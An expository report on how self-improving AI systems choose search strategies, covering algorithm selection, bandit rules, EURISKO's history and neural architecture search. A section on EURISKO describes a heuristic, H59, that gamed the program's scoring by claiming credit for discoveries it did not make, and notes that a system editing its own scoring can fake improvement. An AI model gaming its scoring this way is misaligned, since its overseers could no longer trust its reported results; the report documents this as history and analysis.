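# Choosing the search strategy in self-improving AI systems, and how this differs from AutoML

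## What a search strategy is and why a system might choose its own

Many AI systems improve programs by trial and error. A language model proposes a change to a program, a computer runs and scores the result, and the system keeps or drops the change. The program may be a scheduling rule for a data centre, a procedure for training a neural network, or the code of the AI system itself. Every such system needs a search strategy, a rule that decides which earlier version to build on and what kind of change to try next. In most systems, people write this rule and it stays the same throughout the search. A smaller group of systems choose, tune or write their own.

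This topic draws on older discussions of AutoML and recursive self-improvement. AutoML (automated machine learning) is software that chooses models, settings and training pipelines for a dataset, usually with a search method that its engineers wrote. In recursive self-improvement, an improved system carries out the next round of improvement on itself. Some forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" assume that a system able to improve its own way of finding improvements will find later ones faster. To judge that assumption, we need to know which part of the system changes and which part stays fixed.

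### The parts of a search

In *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*, Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues describe how Google staff used an optimisation program called Vizier to improve chocolate chip cookies over 144 experiments. The design space is the set of all candidates that a search could try. At first it held every recipe with 150 to 500 grams of sugar, up to half a teaspoon of salt and 114 to 228 grams of chocolate chips (dark, milk or white). Vanilla and the share of brown sugar also had set ranges. The amounts of flour, butter and egg were fixed, so a recipe with twice the butter was outside the space and no search strategy could have found it.

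Vizier's search strategy was to fit a statistical model to all the scores so far and then propose the recipe with the largest expected improvement. A cook would probably start from the best batch yet instead, and either adjust one amount slightly or abandon the recipe and try another type of cookie. These are two examples of operators, which are the kinds of change a search can make to a candidate.

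*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition of a strategy for searching over code. The strategy takes the record of everything tried so far and returns a parent to modify, an operator, and sometimes a few other candidates as inspiration. A language model then writes the new candidate. The operator can be local refinement (tune a number, reorder some logic), structural variation (switch to another family of algorithm) or a free-form change with no limit on its scope.

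The inner loop is the search that produces designs, which in the cookie project meant proposing, baking and tasting recipes and recording the results. The outer loop is whatever changes how the inner loop searches. People ran the outer loop in the cookie project. They widened an ingredient's range when the best recipes seemed to lie near its limit, and once the experiment moved to Google's headquarters, they let chefs edit Vizier's suggestions before baking. This report concerns systems in which software takes over some of the outer loop's work.

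### Three meanings of "region"

For choosing a strategy, a region is any area where the same search strategy tends to work. Researchers apply this idea to three different things, and the differences matter in practice.

A region can be a kind of problem. Liu and colleagues contrast packing problems, where small adjustments to a nearly valid arrangement keep improving it, with the problem of placing AI models on graphics processors. There, refining a simple "send it to the least loaded machine" rule soon stops helping, and progress requires restating the task as one of filling bins. Something similar happened with the cookies. Tasters in California preferred much less sugar than one of the two best Pittsburgh recipes contained, and little or no cayenne pepper, which many in Pittsburgh liked. Kochanski and colleagues suspect that this difference is why using the Pittsburgh scores in California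 helped less than they had hoped.

A region can also be part of a single design space. Among recipes, for example, small adjustments make sense for those that are already pleasant, but halving the salt won't fix one with far too much cayenne.

Lastly, a region can be a stage of a run. It makes sense to explore widely early on, when little is known, and to exploit what the search has learned later. Adriaensen, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, give this as their general reason for letting an algorithm's settings vary while it runs. They distinguish three kinds of policy: one setting for a whole family of problems, one for each problem, and one that responds to the state of the run.

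A system needs different information to adapt its search strategy to the kind of problem, the stage of a run, or the part of the design space. It can recognise the kind of problem from features of the task before the search starts. It can tell what stage a run has reached only from the scores as they come in. To exploit differences between parts of the design space, it needs some measure of where its current candidate lies.

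### Rice's problem

John Rice posed the algorithm selection problem, the question of how to match methods to problems, in 1976. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues state it in modern form in *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018). Given a set of problem instances, a set of algorithms, and a measure of how well each algorithm does on each instance, the task is to construct a selector, a function that assigns one of the algorithms to every instance, to maximize overall performance. Practical solutions took about two decades to appear. They compute quick-to-compute features of an instance, such as its size, and learn which algorithm tends to perform best on instances with such features.

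A selector is pointless if it does worse than always using the single best algorithm, the one with the best overall record. The upper limit for any selector choosing from the same set of algorithms is a perfect selector, which picks the best one for every instance. The gap in performance between the single best algorithm and the perfect selector is the most that selection can gain. Kerschke and colleagues report that leading selectors for combinatorial problems close between 25 and 96 percent of this gap. The gap is wide only when each algorithm performs best on instances where others do badly.

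### The no free lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. This seems to rule out any gain from matching the search strategy to the problem. They assume a finite number of designs and scores, define a "problem" as any assignment of scores to designs, and count only trials of new designs.

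A small example with three designs, each either good or bad, shows why. There are eight possible problems, and whichever design a strategy tries first is good in four of them. If that design is bad, four problems remain, and whichever design the strategy tries next is good in two of them. So every strategy finds a good design within two trials in exactly six of the eight problems. Past scores carry no information about untried designs, because the average gives equal weight to every possible combination of good and bad among them. Hill climbing, which moves towards better scores, therefore does no better on this average than a rule that moves towards worse ones.

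The theorem also covers systems that choose their own strategies. Wolpert and Macready define an algorithm as any rule that uses the points visited so far and their scores to choose a new point to visit. An inner loop that searches and an outer loop that switches its strategy based on the scores together form such a rule, so choosing its own strategy gives a system no advantage when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

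But nobody faces all possible problems. In most of them, a design's score is unrelated to the scores of similar designs. Kerschke and colleagues point out that the problems people care about have compact descriptions and so cannot be arbitrary in this way. They also complain that people often credit the theorem for the ordinary fact that different algorithms perform best on different instances. Large gains are possible on structured problems.

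Wolpert and Macready stress that the existence of structure in a problem does not by itself justify any particular algorithm; someone has to know the structure and use it to choose the algorithm. They also show that, without further assumptions, an algorithm's past performance on a problem does not predict its future performance on that problem. An outer loop that replaces search strategies that have stopped working therefore relies on the assumption that recent results predict later ones. That assumption is usually sensible, but it can fail.

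### A worked example

Suppose a system has 50 trials to spend in each of two regions. In the smooth region a small refinement succeeds with chance 0.5 and a structural rewrite with chance 0.1. In the rugged region refinements almost never help, succeeding with chance 0.02, while rewrites succeed with chance 0.2. The expected number of successes depends on the plan:

| Plan | Smooth region | Rugged region | Total |
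|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement everywhere | 25 | 1 | 26 |
| Rewrites everywhere | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| The right method in each region | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Five trials of each method, then the better one | 23 | 9.1 | 32.1 |

Refinement is the best single method, but the perfect selector gets 9 more successes, or 35 percent more. A system that does not know the success rates must use some of its trials to learn them. If it tries each method five times in each region and then uses the remaining 40 trials on the better one, its expected total is 32.1 successes.

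That last figure is optimistic because it assumes that five trials of each method always reveal the better one. In the rugged region, both methods fail all five trials 30 percent of the time. If the system chooses the method with more successes and breaks ties at random, it picks the worse method about 20 percent of the time in the rugged region and 8 percent in the smooth one, and the expected total falls to about 29.4. Choosing a method for each region still beats using refinement everywhere, but testing and wrong choices use up more than half of the possible gain.

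A fixed menu limits how well the system can do, here to 35 percent, however cleverly it chooses. To do better, it needs a kind of change that is not on the menu. For instance, a new kind of change that succeeded with probability 0.4 in the rugged region would raise the limit to 45 percent.

Real research agents show a similar pattern with a smaller gap. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them on 18 machine learning tasks. All six had the same language model, code editor and budget of 100 steps, so only their strategies differed. One of them, Autoresearch, is a greedy hill climber that keeps a change only if the validation score improves. The paper also introduced a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which starts out greedy and branches out from several candidates once progress stalls. On the nine tasks where improvements turned up most readily, Autoresearch came first,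 with a mean gain of 0.349, where 1 is the full range of the metric. On the other nine, where improvements were sparse, it came sixth of seven, with 0.035. AdaptiveSearch gained 0.345 on the first group and 0.071 on the second.

AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208 over all 18 tasks, compared with 0.193 for the best of the original six agents, a tree-search agent called The AI Scientist v2. This result is only suggestive, because Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks after the fact, using the agents' own runs, and tested AdaptiveSearch on the same tasks that had given them the idea. A test on tasks that played no part in the design would give stronger evidence. Their per-task results also allow a rough estimate of the most that choosing among the six agents could achieve. Picking the best agent for every task gives a mean of 0.223, about 16 percent above The AI Scientist v2, but this overstates what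 a perfect selector could achieve, since some of those wins must be luck.

The size of the gap depends on the operators as well as on the strategies that deploy them. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately on past machine learning contests from the competition site Kaggle. Their best pairing raised the share of contests in which an agent earned a medal from 39.6 to 47.7 percent, and they conclude that the combination matters. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that, in the same experiments, elaborate search policies added little when they had only the operators of AIDE, an earlier agent that searches a tree of programs. Similarly, in the worked example, choosing between refinements and rewrites would make no difference if both succeeded equally often everywhere.

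### Learning which option pays: the UCB1 rule

Spending exactly five trials on each method wastes trials when one method is obviously better and stops too soon when the two are close. A bandit rule divides trials more flexibly. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payoffs. He must balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying the ones he has hardly played.

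The rule that recurs most often in this literature is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed. It applies to payoffs between 0 and 1. As Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, writes it out, one tries every option once and from then on always takes the option with the highest value of

mean payoff + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

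where n is the number of trials so far and nᵢ the number spent on option i. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as an option collects trials of its own and creeps up while the others collect theirs.

Suppose that after 20 trials in the smooth region, the system has tried 14 refinements, of which 7 succeeded, and 6 rewrites, of which 1 succeeded. Refinement scores 0.50 + √(2 ln 20 / 14) = 0.50 + 0.65 = 1.15. Rewriting scores 0.17 + √(2 ln 20 / 6) = 0.17 + 1.00 = 1.17. The rule therefore selects a rewrite, although rewrites have succeeded at only a third the rate of refinements. If that rewrite fails, its score drops to 1.08 while refinement's rises to 1.16, so the next trial is a refinement.

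Auer and colleagues measured the rule by its regret, the expected loss from not having played the best option every time. They proved that UCB1's regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of trials, so the loss per trial approaches zero over a long run. The bound is less useful for short runs. In the smooth region, with 50 trials, it allows a loss of about 80 successes, although the worst possible plan loses only 20. The rule may still do well on short runs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and a system that must train a model for each trial can seldom run many trials.

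Another difficulty is that the guarantee for UCB1 assumes each option's average payoff stays constant, which is rarely true in a search. *TIDE* (2026), a paper on designing heuristics with language models, notes that the performance of operators shifts considerably from one stage of a search to the next. Researchers in evolutionary computation had encountered this problem by 2008, when DaCosta and colleagues used UCB1 to choose operators and added a statistical test that restarts the rule when conditions appear to have changed, as *Rethinking Selection in Generational Genetic Algorithms to Solve Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2024) recounts.

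### Five degrees of choice

A system that uses a bandit rule chooses its own strategy in a sense, but only from options that people supplied and by a rule that people wrote. "Choosing its own strategy" can also mean much more than this, and a five-step scale distinguishes the cases.

1. People fix the strategy and the system applies it unchanged. Autoresearch, the greedy hill climber, works this way.
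2. The system tunes the settings of a strategy whose form people wrote, such as the share of trials that go to refinement.
3. The system selects a strategy from a menu. Rice's selectors belong here, and so do UCB1 applied to operators, AdaptiveSearch with its menu of two, and those AutoML systems that pick their own search policy.
4. The system writes a new strategy, usually as program code, but people wrote the outer loop that does the writing, and the system cannot alter it.
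5. The system writes strategies by means of a procedure that it can also edit.

There is no sharp line between tuning and selecting. Kerschke and colleagues observe that every combination of settings can count as a separate algorithm, so tuning is selecting from a very large set. Moving from selecting strategies to writing them is a larger change. Up to step 3, the system can only use strategies that people have already described, at least implicitly, so it can do no better than a perfect selector. At step 4, the limit depends on what strategies the system can invent and how well it can tell good ones from bad ones.

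A system can change its settings during a run and still sit low on the scale. Adriaensen and colleagues give the example of learning rate schedules, which adjust the size of a neural network's training steps as training proceeds. People usually design the rule for these adjustments, and such a system sits at step 1. The scale ranks systems by who decides how the search goes, so a higher step does not mean better results, and how well a system decides has to be measured. On FML-bench, Autoresearch averaged 0.192, almost level with The AI Scientist v2 and its four stages of tree search, while AIRA, an agent whose tree search has more theory behind it, tied for last.

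A system that picks a better search strategy at any step can find more improvements with the same number of trials. Those improvements may also help it find the next strategy sooner, in which case the gains compound. In growth models, whether this happens depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

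## EURISKO: an early program that revised its own search rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived EURISKO in 1976 and spent the next six years developing it. The program looked for new ideas in mathematics, chip design, a science-fiction war game and several other fields. It followed heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try generalising it". The heuristics determined what to work on and what kind of change to try, so together they formed a search strategy, which EURISKO could rewrite. Lenat wanted this ability because his earlier program, AM, had stalled without it.

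### Why AM ran out of discoveries

*Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) describes AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using 250 heuristics. The heuristics proposed small tasks, which AM kept on an agenda ranked by how promising each task looked. AM began with about a hundred concepts, such as the union of two sets, but no concept of number. Within an hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems, including arithmetic and the unique factorisation of numbers into primes.

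*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) explains how AM got from sets to numbers. To test whether two sets were equal, AM took an element of the first, checked that the second contained it, removed it from both, and repeated until both were empty. Random pairs of sets almost never passed. One of AM's heuristics was to generalise any test that succeeded so rarely, so AM dropped the check that the second set contained the element. The new procedure removed one element from each set at a time and succeeded if both ran out together, which happens when the sets have the same number of elements.

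AM's heuristics never changed, and its discoveries slowed as its concepts moved further from the ones it started with. Definitions that had taken two lines of code grew to half a page, and small changes to them seldom produced anything useful. AM also lacked heuristics suited to the fields it had opened up. It found both unique factorisation and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), but could not tell in advance that the first would matter more. People who enter a new field learn its rules of thumb along with its facts, and Lenat decided that a discovery program would have to learn both too.

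### Rules that act on rules

In *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), every concept is a "unit", a record with named slots. The unit for a spaceship's energy gun, for example, has slots for its type, its creator and its worth (a score between 0 and 1,000). Heuristics are also units, with slots for a quick test of whether the rule might apply, a stricter test, the actions to take, and records of past results. A heuristic that modifies concepts can therefore modify other heuristics, or itself.

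EURISKO runs three nested loops. It picks a topic, such as games, takes the most promising task from that topic's agenda, then finds and runs the heuristics relevant to the task. Afterwards it records the time spent and the results. A failed task usually goes back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time. Designing a ship and revising a rule are both tasks on an agenda, so EURISKO uses the same process for the inner loop of design and the outer loop of rule revision.

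Some heuristics wrote other heuristics. One looked for two slots in a unit that hold the same type of value, and wrote a rule recommending the case where the two values are equal. It produced the rule "study what happens when both inputs are the same" from the unit for functions, which has slots for a first and a second input. In arithmetic, that rule turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. In the war game, it led to the idea of using warships as the fuel tenders that had to stay behind the battle, so that damaged ships could swap places with fresh ones. But AM had already used this rule, so EURISKO had only rediscovered something Lenat already knew.

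The history of a heuristic called R26 is a better example of revision. R26 looks for a concept in which a normally dull slot holds something more interesting than a normally important slot of the same type, then builds a new concept with the interesting contents in the important slot. For instance, a concept's examples are usually more interesting than its non-examples, but the non-examples of "product of two smaller numbers" include the primes. A special case of R26 led to the concept of prime numbers by making those non-examples the examples of a new concept.

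EURISKO later applied R26 to itself. The rule used a lot of computing time, so the slot that checked whether there was enough time mattered far more than it did for most heuristics. The revised version included ample computing time in its quick test of relevance. It proved more useful than the original, its worth rose as the original's fell, and EURISKO eventually archived the old rule.

Failures also led to new rules. EURISKO once generalised a heuristic, H12, by changing "and" to "or" in its quick test. The new version passed the test much more often but was relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake, such as "never replace 'and' with 'or' in a condition" and "never generalise the quick test". Most of these were too sweeping, so the program followed each one only some of the time and kept records. The first survived,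 as did a variant of the second.

EURISKO is at step 5 of the five-step scale because it could also revise the heuristics that wrote new heuristics. The program could edit its top-level loop too, but Lenat reports that this always caused bugs. He included very general methods such as hill climbing among the heuristics, but few of them ever produced a useful result, so their worth scores sank. Narrower rules did better, as one would expect if different regions call for different strategies.

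Lenat calls his examples anecdotal, and they don't show how often a revised rule was better than the old one. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a simulation of biological evolution in which EURISKO learned which changes tend to go together in successful animals, such as thicker fur and smaller ears. Lenat says the simulated animals hardly improved under random mutation but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations, though he gives no figures.

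### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success came in Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament based on the game Traveller. Each player has a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships, and the rules fill more than 100 pages. Lenat described the game to EURISKO in 146 units, which he entered by hand, and gave it a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships.

EURISKO then altered the fleet, simulated a battle and compared the winner with the loser. It wrote several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winning design, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it built fleets that followed one rule but not the others, and ran more battles. The changes to the fleet were random at first, but later EURISKO used the surviving rules to choose them, and the fleet moved towards smaller, more numerous ships with heavier armour.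 One rule was to choose values close to an extreme but not at it, and the final fleet had 96 ships.

Most of the fleet's 96 ships were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, the fleet lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed 5 of the opponent's 20. After five exchanges, the opponent had no ships left and EURISKO's side had about 45. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

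The organisers changed the game's rules for 1982, which made many of the best designs illegal or useless, but most of the general heuristics still held. Using the near-extreme heuristic, EURISKO quickly designed a ship with almost no defence. This ship filled a key role in a very different fleet, which also won. The second win is better evidence that the program had learned how to search, since heuristics from one version of the game helped in another. But Lenat didn't run the program without those heuristics, so nobody knows how much time they saved.

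Lenat also did part of the outer loop's work himself. Each morning he reviewed the night's results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to EURISKO, and thought that neither could have won alone. Another entrant came second in 1981 with a similar but less extreme fleet, so at least one other player had found part of the winning idea.

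Many of the discoveries were loopholes in the game. A hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

### The rule that claimed credit

EURISKO's scoring system also had a loophole. One of the first heuristics the program generated, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat could not at first see why. After watching it closely, he found that whenever a new conjecture had high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it gained credit for discoveries to which it had contributed nothing.

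EURISKO's heuristics had full access to its code and could have altered any safeguard written there, so deleting H59 would not have solved the problem. Lenat eventually set aside a small body of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Any system that can edit both its search rules and the way it scores them has the same weakness, because a change to the scoring can look like an improvement in the search.

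Another heuristic was to remove every heuristic that EURISKO had written. EURISKO had written this one too, and happened to remove it among the first.

### Representation and the slowing of progress

Lenat had assumed that heuristics could improve one another as they had improved mathematical concepts. For years the results were nearly always useless. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attribute this to representation, the form in which a program stores its ideas.

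AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so small changes to these programs tended to produce other meaningful concepts. For instance, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. Heuristics fit Lisp much less well. Their conditions and actions could each run to more than a page of code, and changing a line or two usually ruined them. Lenat gradually split this code among dozens of specialised slots. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful heuristics.

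The number of expressions a search may have to try grows quickly with their length. If a language has 20 symbols and a useful idea takes six of them to write, there are 64 million possible expressions of that length. Adding a new symbol for each half of the idea shortens it to two symbols, and the language, now with 22 symbols, has 484 expressions of that length.

On this account, progress slows because each discovery builds on earlier ones and takes longer to express in the old vocabulary. Fewer changes then produce anything useful, until someone extends the vocabulary. EURISKO could do some of this extending itself. When its chip designs overloaded a slot called "Parts", it replaced the slot with separate ones for gates, wires and other components. But much of the vocabulary that made the program work came from Lenat.

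EURISKO's results varied widely between fields. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. It did better on three-dimensional chips, where *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) reports some novel designs and design rules. Lenat concluded that the method suits barely explored fields that a computer can simulate. He acknowledged that this explanation was circular, since he had drawn the criteria from the same successes and failures. Even in Traveller, one of the most suitable fields, the program ran out of things to try during one run and a few days later merged the game's dwindling agenda into the one for games in general.

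Haase reached a similar view of representation while rebuilding EURISKO at MIT as a program called Cyrano. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he argued that such programs need a close link between the form of an expression and its meaning. But the explanation remained largely untested. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained that year that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to establish why AM succeeded and then failed.

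### The Yudkowsky–Hanson exchange

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself explosively. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thought it could, suggested that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. He thought it stalled because it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. It changed itself by simple rules or by trial and error, and each improvement led to too few others. If he is right, EURISKO's failure is weak evidence about how a system that understands its own design would perform.

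Robin Hanson, an economist who expected more gradual progress, objected that this ignored Lenat's own theory. Lenat had come to believe that programs like EURISKO knew too little to learn much, so he had moved on to Cyc, a project to enter a vast amount of common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found this view plausible. If it is correct, access to its own search rules is not enough for a system to improve rapidly, because it must also accumulate a great deal of knowledge, which may be slow.

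Yudkowsky answered by pointing to his earlier essays, one of which compares entering facts by hand to building a calculator from a list of known sums, which never gives the machine the ability to add. Both men thought EURISKO lacked some kind of knowledge but disagreed about whether it needed a few deep ideas or many particular facts. EURISKO's history fits either view. It counts against the simpler idea that a program will keep accelerating once it can edit its own search rules, though Lenat never measured how quickly improvements became harder to find.

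### The recovered source code

Lenat did not release EURISKO's code, so for decades outsiders could not examine it. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that one of the published papers left programmers unsure even what the main loop looked like. In November 2023, a programmer searched for file names from Lenat's thesis on AM. The search led to Lenat's files in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system, as White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. A password had protected the files until Lenat's death earlier that year.

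Another programmer, seveno4, has published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on Medley, a revived form of the Lisp system Lenat used. It needed almost no changes, according to White_Flame, though some of Lenat's later work at Xerox may be lost. Neither programmer reports that the program has repeated any of Lenat's discoveries. But with a working copy, researchers can compare EURISKO as Lenat wrote it to the same program with its heuristics frozen, a comparison missing from the original papers.

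## Neural architecture search and AutoML-Zero: new designs found by a fixed search method

EURISKO could rewrite its own search rules. Most later work on AutoML took the simpler approach of keeping the search strategy fixed and searching only for better designs. Neural architecture search (NAS) applies this approach to the structure of neural networks. It has produced many good designs, but comparisons with random search suggest that the search strategies often contributed little to them.

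### The three parts of NAS

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides NAS into three parts: the design space (which NAS papers usually call the search space), the search method, and the evaluation method, which estimates how good each candidate is.

Most NAS methods design a small building block, called a cell, and stack or repeat it to form a network. In one standard design space for networks that predict the next word of a text, a cell has eight nodes. Each node takes its input from one earlier point in the cell and applies one of four simple functions. The first node has one possible input, the second has two, and so on, which gives 8! × 4⁸, or about 2.6 billion, possible cells. People chose the number of nodes, the four functions and the larger network around the cell.

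Evaluating candidates takes the most computation. Early methods trained every candidate fully, which took thousands of GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Later methods stop training weak candidates early, or use weight sharing, in which all candidates use a single set of trained weights, so none has to be trained separately during the search.

### Three search methods

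Zoph and Le, two Google researchers, started the modern wave of NAS with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their "controller" is a neural network that writes a description of another network, one setting at a time. The system builds and trains that network, then measures its accuracy on validation data. A training algorithm uses this accuracy as a reward, adjusting the controller to make it more likely to repeat choices that led to high accuracy. The work used 800 GPUs for two weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023).

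*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) uses evolution instead. The method keeps a population of networks, repeatedly draws a random sample from it, and copies the best network in the sample with a random change. It removes the oldest networks regardless of score, so a lucky score can't keep a network in the population indefinitely, and its lineage continues only if its descendants also score well. This search produced AmoebaNet-A, the first evolved network to surpass hand-designed ones on ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark. In a controlled comparison, evolution found good networks somewhat faster than reinforcement learning and ended at about the same quality.

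*DARTS* (2018) turns the choice of structure into a problem for gradient descent, the method that trains a network's ordinary weights. Instead of choosing one operation for each connection in a cell, it runs all of them and adds up their outputs. Each operation has an adjustable score α, and its share of the total is

exp(α) / sum of exp(α) over all the operations.

If three operations have scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A small change in a score now makes a small change in the network's error, so gradient descent can improve the scores. DARTS looks for the scores that give the lowest error on validation data after the network's weights have been trained to minimise the error on training data. Fully training the weights for each set of scores would take too long, so DARTS approximates the trained weights with a single gradient step, as *Understanding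 and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) explains. It alternates between adjusting the weights and adjusting the scores, then keeps the operation with the largest share on each connection.

| Method | What changes during the search | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning controller | The controller's weights, and so the networks it proposes | The available settings and the rule that trains the controller |
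| Ageing evolution | The population of networks | The mutations and the rules for choosing parents and removing networks |
| DARTS | The network's weights and the scores of its operations | The layout of the cell, the menu of operations and the gradient steps |

The controller is the hardest to place on the five-step scale, but step 1 describes it better than step 2 (tuning a strategy). Training adjusts the weights that determine what it proposes next, which resembles tuning a strategy. But Vizier's statistical model of cookie recipes also changed with every batch, while its strategy stayed the same. None of the three methods can change how it learns from its results.

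### How random search nearly caught up

An obvious test of a search method is whether it beats random choices from the same design space. Early papers made this test too easy by using few random architectures. ENAS, a reinforcement-learning method that introduced weight sharing, was compared with only one. DARTS was compared with the best of 8 on a language task and the best of 24 on an image task.

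Li and Talwalkar gave random search a fairer test. For the language task, they used weight sharing to evaluate 2,000 random cells in each of four trials, then retrained the most promising ones. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that remain plausible at each step, so lower is better. Random search reached 55.5, compared with 55.7 for DARTS and 56.3 for ENAS. With different random seeds it reached only 56.5, a larger difference than any between the three methods. A hand-designed network had already reached 54.4. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, random search with early stopping had an error of 2.85 percent, compared with 2.89 percent for ENAS, though DARTS did better than both.

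A single architecture chosen at random, without any search, can be hard to beat. In *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) ran each method ten times and compared the average results. On the language task, random architectures averaged a perplexity of 60.13, better than DARTS (60.61) and NAO (61.99) but worse than ENAS (59.88). On CIFAR-10, ENAS and NAO beat random architectures by 0.35 and 0.42 percentage points, which were statistically significant but small gains.

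Weight sharing was part of the reason, because it gave the search methods poor information about which candidates were good. Yu and colleagues ranked the same architectures with and without weight sharing and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The agreement was −0.004 on the language task and 0.195 on the image task. When the image methods trained each candidate separately instead, they clearly beat random choice.

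Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight search methods on five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the method did worse than the average random architecture from its own design space. The largest improvement over the random average on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points, whereas switching from the simplest training recipe to the most elaborate one raised accuracy by more than 3 points. They trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space, and all had accuracies between 96.2 and 97.6 percent. Replacing the set of operations with a deliberately poor one lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points.

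Most of the gains therefore came from people, who built design spaces where nearly every design works and training recipes that help every candidate. A network that beats hand-designed ones is not, by itself, evidence of a good search strategy. Measuring how much the strategy can matter requires a space where good designs are rare.

### AutoML-Zero

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) built such a space at Google for *AutoML-Zero*. They wanted to find whole machine learning algorithms from basic mathematics, without assuming that the answer would be a neural network.

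Each candidate is a program with three functions. Setup runs once and prepares the program's memory. Predict receives an example, such as an image, and outputs a prediction. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change the memory. The computer alternates between Predict and Learn on the training examples, then runs Predict alone on new ones to measure the error. Each line of a program applies one of 65 operations, such as multiplying a vector by a number. Real and colleagues chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school and left out derivatives and all machine learning concepts.

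The search is the ageing evolution described above, with programs in place of networks. The population holds 100 to 1,000 programs, which all start empty. In each cycle, the computer removes the oldest program, picks ten others at random, copies the best of the ten and usually mutates the copy. A mutation can add or delete a line, replace a whole function with random lines, or change one argument of a line, such as a constant.

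Good programs are extremely rare in AutoML-Zero's search space. Real and colleagues first tried linear regression, the task of predicting a number from a weighted sum of inputs, and made it easier by supplying only the necessary operations and fixing the length of each function. Even so, only about one random program in 10 million beat a standard hand-written algorithm. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its lead grew as the tasks became harder. On nonlinear data, random search found nothing. As the no free lunch theorem requires, evolution's advantage depends on structure in the problem. Programs that are partly right score better than empty ones, so evolution can build on them.

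Evolution also rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network. Real and colleagues generated data from small neural networks with random weights and gave the search only the operations such networks need. When the data came from one network, the evolved program contained that network's weights. With data from many networks, the program needed different weights for each, and evolution produced code that learned them by gradient descent.

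The main experiment used all 65 operations and small image tasks, such as telling two kinds of object apart. The best program added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, rescaled its gradients and combined the weights from every step of training. Researchers already knew these techniques, but nobody had built them into the search. On held-out test images, the program scored 84.06 percent, compared with 82.22 percent for a two-layer neural network and 77.65 percent for a simple linear method. Real and colleagues tuned both baselines with as much computing as they used to find and tune the evolved program.

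Each run of the search used 10,000 processes for about five days, or roughly 137 years of processor time, and only 13 of 20 runs beat the hand-designed reference on new tasks. People then had to simplify the code, work out what it did and correct settings that suited the original tasks only by coincidence. The design space also could not express convolution or batch normalisation, which the best image networks relied on.

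The evolved algorithms adapted to the kind of problem. When Real and colleagues supplied only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs produced programs that added noise in a way that helps when data are scarce, but none of 30 runs did so with 800 examples. When they shortened training, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 with longer training.

But only the learning algorithms adapted, and the search that found them was the same each time. An AutoML-Zero program receives only training examples. It has no access to the population, the mutations or the scoring, so no discovered program could change how evolution searches for the next one. Real and colleagues cite Lenat's work as an early search for self-improving programs, and say that they "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement". Between experiments, people made the search four times faster by having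 it recognise programs that behave identically, and another five times faster by having it abandon weak candidates early.

### Discovering a learning rule

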